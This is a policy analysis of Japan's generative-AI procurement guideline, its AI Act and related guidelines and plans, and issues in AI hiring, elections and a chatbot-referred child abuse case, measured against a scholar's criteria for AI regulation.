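The government approved the first edition of the Digital Agency's guideline, *The Guideline for Japanese Governments’ Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2025), on 27 May 2025. The revised edition, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), dates from 12 June 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 September. Officials must comply with it, even though it is called a guideline. Each ministry must appoint a chief AI officer, who judges the risk of each planned use by considering whether an error could do serious harm, who will use the system, and whether an official will check its output.

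This comes close to the case-based rules Kudo wanted. A tool that answers emails without an official checking the replies counts as high-risk even when only one ministry uses it. A search tool that summarises public services for registered users and directs them to the right page is low-risk. The chief AI officer reports probable high-risk projects to an expert advisory board, for which the Digital Agency provides the secretariat. The officer makes the final decision on whether a project is high-risk.

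The guideline also includes the kind of incident rules she requested. It defines "risk cases", such as discriminatory output or a false answer that harms someone who relied on it. Each ministry must prepare a procedure for them and report to the board both when a case occurs and after dealing with it. The weak point is that the supplier may hold the data needed to find out what went wrong, and ministries need only consider a contract term requiring it to hand over such data or accept an audit.

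All 25 ministries and agencies were using generative AI by the end of December 2025, and none had reported a risk case, according to the Digital Agency's summary for the March 2026 advisory board. Perhaps nothing serious had happened, or staff may not have recognised or reported a case.

Chief AI officers send the board an overview of their ministries' systems about once a quarter, and each ministry audits its own systems. Under the guideline, sharing useful audit findings with the board is desirable but not compulsory. The guideline does not require ministries to publish their risk assessments, as Canada's rules do, or a record of each tool, as Britain's do. Someone whose application went wrong might therefore not be able to find out from a public register whether AI was involved.

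The guideline's biggest gap is in the older risks on Kudo's list, because it covers only generative AI. It also excludes systems that handle sensitive information on national security or public order, and it only encourages local governments to refer to it. It would therefore not cover a conventional program that scores immigration applications or a city's system for allocating nursery places. For AI outside its scope, the guideline recommends that ministries manage the risks themselves, using it and the AI Guidelines for Business as references.

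Under the guideline, officials should support innovation by using an existing scheme that gives credit to digital start-ups in tenders, and should consider the Digital Agency's online marketplace. These measures may help small firms sell to the state, but they fall short of the overall design Kudo wanted, in which the state would support a product from research to its first large order.

### What suppliers must promise

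The guideline does not bind suppliers directly, so officials pass its requirements on through tenders and contracts, using a checklist of 33 items. Some apply to almost every purchase, such as protecting against prompt injection and designing the system so that the government can change suppliers later. Others apply in particular settings. For example, a chatbot for the general public must make clear that its answers do not come from a person. Officials can drop or adjust requirements to suit the project.

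If a cloud company has registered its AI platform under ISMAP, the individual models on it now need no separate registration. Ministries must still apply the AI guideline, because a secure platform can host a model that gives false answers. They must also seek advice from the national cybersecurity office on services with servers abroad, where a foreign government could inspect or seize data. This addresses some of Kudo's worry about foreign services, though it would not keep a service running if a conflict cut it off.

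Kudo's slides mention a Californian distinction between buying AI intentionally and buying it incidentally, as a component of something else. Japan's guideline also covers the second case. If a ministry discovers only after building a system that it contains generative AI, and the use may be high-risk, the ministry must report to the board at that point.

Under the first item on the checklist, bidders must be able to declare that they understand and follow the common principles of the AI Guidelines for Business. Purchasing can thus give more force to soft law, because a company that wants the contract has a reason to follow these voluntary guidelines. However, the declaration is easy to make, and the suggested evidence is a checklist that the company fills in itself. Hirano's memorandum on hiring included a warning that audits without real independence can give "false assurance". The same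 could happen here if officials never check the answers.

Officials' bargaining power also has limits. They must obtain information about a system's model and performance, but need only make a reasonable effort to get details of its training data.

### Contracts and the companies outside them

The ministry can enforce a term in a signed contract, so the term is not soft law. If a supplier promised to filter out discriminatory output and failed, the ministry could demand a repair or use the contract's other remedies. But the term binds only the supplier that agreed to it, and a citizen misled by the chatbot would normally have no right to enforce it. The published checklist, however, is soft law for a bank or hospital that chooses to copy it into its own tenders. According to Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes, an unnamed panel member said in August 2024 that public procurement falls between hard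 law and soft law. The member thought this made it relatively easy to tackle, since the government would be dealing with its own conduct.

Purchasing rules do little about companies that do not want the government's business. An employer can buy software that ranks job applicants from a vendor that has never bid for a public contract. Consumer advisers told the panel about investment scams that used AI in social media advertising, and the people running those scams will not bid for government contracts. A careless firm can also avoid the rules by not bidding. Constraining any of them requires either a law that applies whether or not they sell to the state, or customers who insist on similar terms.

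Kudo's August argument about regulatory density raises a further problem for purchasing, though she does not apply it there. Officials wrote the checklist, and a council of officials approved it without a vote in the Diet. Officials consulted the public on the revised guideline from 18 March to 8 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Agency opened consultation on guidelines for procurement and utilisation*. Officials who wanted to please an important supplier could also weaken a requirement, and the Diet might not notice.

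## Japan's AI Act and Kudo's later work

The Panel on AI Systems met on 26 December 2024, the date on Kudo's purchasing slides, to discuss a draft interim report that recommended a modest statute. Officials explained in 内閣府's *第5回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024) that Japan would still rely mainly on existing laws and guidelines, and that any new restriction should protect only rights and interests that truly needed it. The statute would create a central body for AI policy and have the state write a guideline in line with the Hiroshima AI Process. It would also let officials investigate serious incidents and advise companies. Officials valued voluntary efforts but thought these measures needed a legal basis to be effective.

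The minutes do not name the members who commented. One thought that penalties at this stage would make companies fixate on the details of their duties. Another said that having hard law makes a big difference to foreign companies. Someone also warned that AI would look completely different in three years, and that the law's authority might not extend to the new risks. This last comment resembles Kudo's warning about hollow statutes, but any member could have made it.

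Later that morning Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill, according to the Cabinet Office minutes of the joint meeting. Matsuo, the chair, said the plan went beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law, because it used soft law where needed but gave the government some power to investigate.

During the four-week comment period, about 2,000 individuals sent more than 4,000 comments, many about false information and regulation, and 38 organisations sent 340, according to 内閣府's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). Many organisations asked the government to avoid excessive investigations or certification. Officials added labour law and the suicide prevention law to the report's list of relevant statutes, along with examples of duties to label AI content, but said the substance had not changed. Kudo had wanted officials to reconcile views as well as collect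 them, but these edits show little sign that they did.

The panel finalised the report on 4 February 2025, and the Cabinet approved a bill on 28 February. The Diet passed it on 28 May. Most of the Act took effect on 4 June, and the provisions on the basic plan and the central body followed on 1 September.

### What the Act requires

Most of the Act's 28 articles concern the government. The law-firm network One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) explained in *日本の AI 法制* that only Article 7 is really addressed to companies. Article 7 covers firms that develop or provide AI products and firms that only use AI at work. The responsible minister told the lower house that it also covers foreign companies doing business with people in Japan.

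Under Article 7, companies should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with national and local government measures. The article refers to the Act's basic principles but sets no safety standard of its own.

The government told the Diet that "must cooperate" in the Act meant only a duty to make best efforts, as Hirano recalled in Science Portal's *Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives to AI* (2026). One Asia Lawyers read the wording as stronger than that, and noted that a company that refuses may receive official guidance. Under either reading, the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

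Article 16 requires officials to gather information about AI, analyse cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. They must then use the results to give companies guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures". According to press reports cited by One Asia Lawyers, those measures might include publishing a company's name. In an attached resolution, a lower house committee asked officials to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive demands for disclosure.

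Article 13 requires the state to prepare a guideline in keeping with international norms. A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international and social changes, and to take any necessary measures, but it sets no date for the review. The lower house committee added that if risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, the government should consider regulation matched to the size of the risk.

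### The guideline and the plans

The AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole Cabinet, adopted the Article 13 guideline on 19 December 2025. The guideline lists ten considerations, including fairness, safety and accountability, and does not bind companies. Under it, companies should, for example, involve senior managers in monitoring AI, explain where training data came from within reasonable limits, and work on ways to identify AI-generated content. The guideline sets no absolute standard of conduct, so each organisation decides what suits its role and its use of AI. That makes the guideline adaptable, but an outsider would find it hard to show that a company had fallen short.

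The communications and economy ministries published version 1.2 of the more detailed AI Guidelines for Business on 31 March 2026. The new version also covers the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and of "physical AI", which operates robots and other machines. In April the economy ministry issued guidance on how existing civil liability law applies when AI causes harm. The guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that a person relies on or that replaces human judgment. ABEJA's Furukawa had asked for official explanations of this kind in 2024.

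The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and a second on 14 July 2026, and intends to revise the plan every year for now. In the July plan, it promises to use Article 16 more quickly and to continually review the whole system, including the AI Act, under the name "responsible agile governance". The government is using agile governance to justify revising a statute, which is closer to METI's original meaning than the AI Strategy Team's case for guidelines was.

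In an April discussion draft for the plan, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), a working group of advisers proposed treating some rules as a "perpetual beta" that the government would try out and keep improving. One adviser wanted more caution where a mistake could affect people's lives, bodies or human rights. Officials can withdraw a bad rule more easily than people can recover from the harm it causes, such as a job applicant whose rejection ends a career.

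### The Act against Kudo's criteria

Kudo set out her criteria before the bill existed, so the comparison here applies them to the Act and is not her own verdict.

She first asked whether Japanese law secured human rights, due process and fairness. The Act's basic principles state that improper use of AI can help criminals, leak personal data and infringe rights, and they call for transparency. An upper house committee resolution added that AI must not violate human dignity. But the Act gives individuals no new right to an explanation or an appeal, so any gaps in existing law remain.

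The Act does better at finding gaps. Kudo wanted a survey of the whole government's work, and Article 16 and the headquarters allow the government to do one. Under the April draft, the headquarters would set a direction and ask ministries to check their own rules, and the ministries would report improvements back. A ministry checking its own field could miss problems that belong to no ministry, the kind Kudo worried about most, so the headquarters would have to look for those itself.

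The Act also provides some of the "bridges" to foreign rules that Kudo wanted. The guideline refers to the Hiroshima AI Process and to ISO/IEC 42001, which Japan adopted as a national standard in August 2025, twenty months after the international version. By December 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports under the Hiroshima process. The lower house committee asked the government to accept those reports for domestic purposes, so companies would not have to report twice.

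These links don't replace binding foreign rules. Since 2 August 2026, Japanese companies that offer chatbots or generative AI in the EU have had to meet the EU AI Act's transparency rules, even if they follow Japan's voluntary guideline. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Kudo's demand for a fairly high regulatory density is harder to apply. The Act defines AI by the human abilities it replaces, such as reasoning and judgment, rather than by technique, so the definition should last. But the Act settles little about how companies should behave, and ministers wrote the guideline without a vote in the Diet. Kudo was mainly concerned with new binding rules for large or general-purpose models, and the Act contains none. Its low density therefore does less harm than it would in a law with penalties.

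The one exception is publishing a company's name, which could harm the company more than a small fine would, yet Article 16 does not say when officials may do so or how the company could object. By Kudo's reasoning, the Diet should set the purpose and limits of such a measure. The problem would become much more serious if the Diet added the duties and penalties that a Cabinet Office working group was drafting in autumn 2026.

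Kudo's last criterion was a standing exchange between companies and officials. Japan now has an expert panel under the headquarters, and the panel had met six times by late June 2026. Cabinet Office slides from November 2025 list sixteen members, seven of them from companies including Sony, NEC, ABEJA and Sakana AI. The list does not include Kudo or anyone from a consumer organisation, although a consumer organisation had a seat on the earlier Panel on AI Systems.

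### Trust, enforcement and hiring

The Act depends heavily on companies choosing to cooperate. Kyoko Yoshinaga, who studies technology law and policy at Keio University, argued in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025) that companies in Japan usually do, citing the long relationship between government and industry. A company that ignores a guideline may damage its reputation, lose government support or bring on stricter regulation. Leading companies also help write the guidelines, and so implicitly commit to following them. Many technology companies were already following the earlier guidelines that the ministries merged into the AI Guidelines for Business.

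Yoshinaga defends a "hybrid" model that combines soft law with binding rules for particular fields, such as registration for high-speed algorithmic traders and conditions for self-driving cars. Yoshinaga acknowledges that the model depends on trust, and the government may need stronger measures if voluntary compliance fails. But the article gives no figures on how many companies comply, and the firms that sit on government commissions are probably more careful than average. The panel member's account of foreign companies losing interest in the guidelines also counts against the argument.

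Hirano's concern about hiring shows where reputation may not be enough. Students from Hirano's first seminar group at Chuo University's Faculty of Global Informatics had AI interviews when they looked for work. When Hirano asked why employers had turned them down, they did not know and thought they could do nothing about it. Hirano also described how a program told to reject anyone with a gap of more than six months might exclude a capable woman who had taken time off to have a child. She and everyone else outside the company would see only the rejection, so the filter could hardly damage the company's reputation.

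A US case suggests that publicity can work once somebody discovers a problem. According to Hirano, a civil rights organisation complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about a company that used AI to assess interviews, and the company withdrew the service. That required an organisation with the resources to investigate and a regulator to complain to.

Even so, Hirano largely supports the Act, calling it "semi-hard law". Hirano thinks strict new rules need evidence of actual harm, which Japan did not yet have for many AI risks, and that ministries should first enforce existing laws. If enforcement fails to stop a harm, the failure reveals a gap in the law and provides evidence for a new one. Hirano cites the Equal Employment Opportunity Act as a precedent, because it began without strict rules and gained them as society changed. In 1985 the Act only required employers to make efforts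 to avoid discrimination in recruitment, and the Diet did not prohibit such discrimination until 1997. If strict rules for AI hiring tools took as long, the tools could screen a great many applicants before the rules were in place.

Hirano and Yoshinaga disagree more about what makes companies behave than about the form of the law. Yoshinaga relies mostly on reputation and good relations, with hard law as a backup, while Hirano wants officials to check what companies do. For hiring, Hirano has the better argument, because applicants usually lack the information needed to complain. Officials can look for evidence across many applications, for instance by comparing how often a program rejects men and women with similar records.

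The Act allows such checks but does not guarantee them. An unnamed member told the December 2024 joint meeting that some ministries took AI problems more seriously than others, and asked the Cabinet Office to lead the inspections. Under the April 2026 draft, the AI Safety Institute would give technical support to Article 16 investigations, including those into discriminatory treatment in hiring. An employer could still withhold its data without penalty under the AI Act, so officials might have to rely on any powers they have under labour law.

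Stricter legislation would not necessarily have helped job applicants sooner. The EU's 2024 AI Act classed AI for hiring as high-risk, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027. Japan could enforce its existing discrimination law before then.

### Elections and the Constitution

Japan has set stricter rules for elections, the subject of Kudo's 2018 chapter. From 1 March 2027, anyone who distributes online election material containing AI-made or AI-altered images must label them, according to the communications ministry's outline of the amended law. The duty does not cover trivial edits, or drawings and animation that nobody would mistake for real footage. Large platforms must also take the measures needed to reduce harm to fair elections, adapted to their services.

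In 2018 Kudo described legislation and self-regulation as two possible sources of pressure on platforms. The amendment combines them, since the Diet imposes the duty and the platforms work out much of the detail. It is also an example of the sector-by-sector hard law that Yoshinaga describes.

Kudo may have discussed related questions in the Diet. One of her July 2026 slides cites the webcast of the upper house's Commission on the Constitution for 4 June 2025, the day most of the AI Act took effect. The slide comes soon after her biography, which suggests that she took part, but it gives only the commission's name and the date, so it doesn't establish whether she gave evidence or what she said.

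### From a chatbot to the evening news

Kudo returned to the question of who should protect people in a short paper of 29 May 2026, *AI相談・通報・事件報道をめぐる論点整理* (ELSI NOTE No. 70; 工藤, 2026). She examined a case that had begun four days earlier, in which police arrested a professional baseball manager on suspicion of assaulting his 18-year-old daughter at home. She relied on press reports and stressed that the facts were not yet settled.

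According to those reports, the daughter asked ChatGPT for advice and it directed her to a child guidance centre, a public body that handles suspected child abuse. ChatGPT did not report anyone. The daughter phoned the centre herself, and the centre contacted the police at about 7 p.m. By about 10.30 p.m. the media were reporting the arrest, and the manager resigned the next day. In a letter that the media attributed to her, the daughter wrote that nobody had asked what she wanted before the centre called the police, and that their arrival had surprised her more than anyone. She asked people not to attack those involved online, but some then accused her of ruining her father's career.

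Kudo thinks chatbots can do real good for victims of domestic violence, who often blame themselves and find it easier to approach an anonymous service. But victims also have a right to know that a centre may involve the police, even against their wishes. Kudo proposes that the consequences be explained in stages rather than in a warning from the chatbot at the start, since a long warning could frighten someone in danger out of seeking help. This is a change of practice, and she does not say who should design the stages. The timing would also be difficult, because if the chatbot doesn't mention the police, the centre's staff would have to do so before the caller reveals something that obliges staff to act.

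Kudo describes a trade-off for the centre and the police between leaving someone in a dangerous home and treating a less urgent case as an emergency, which can have serious social consequences. She would accept more unnecessary interventions at first, because officials cannot undo a death or a severe injury. She also considers it good practice for officials, once the person is safe, to check the facts, ask what the person wants, explain what has happened and offer psychological care. The health ministry issued an official notice in 2018 telling centres to work closely with the police, so the government could probably add these steps by revising that notice.

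Kudo proposes soft law for the press. She wants news organisations to reconsider how they handle information from investigations and to correct first reports that turn out to be wrong. Japan's newspaper and broadcasting associations already have standards on fairness and privacy. She does not want a ban on reporting such arrests or naming suspects, because the public needs to know whom the police have arrested to check how the police use their powers. For social media, she recommends dealing with the harm to victims and teaching users that an arrest is not a conviction.

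None of these proposals includes a new statute. That makes sense for the press, because a legal restriction could protect the police from scrutiny. It is less satisfactory for the child guidance centre, a public body that can act against a caller's wishes. Kudo asked in 2024 whether the law secured due process. A legal duty to explain the intervention afterwards would give callers a firmer guarantee than good practice does.

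The AI Act would have helped little, because people took most of the harmful steps after the chatbot had made a reasonable referral. Some social media users still blamed AI for escalating the affair. In a 2025 paper on software that assesses the risk of child abuse, Kudo and Atsuo Kishimoto had similarly found that news coverage made AI a "scapegoat" and drew attention away from the people responsible for the decisions.
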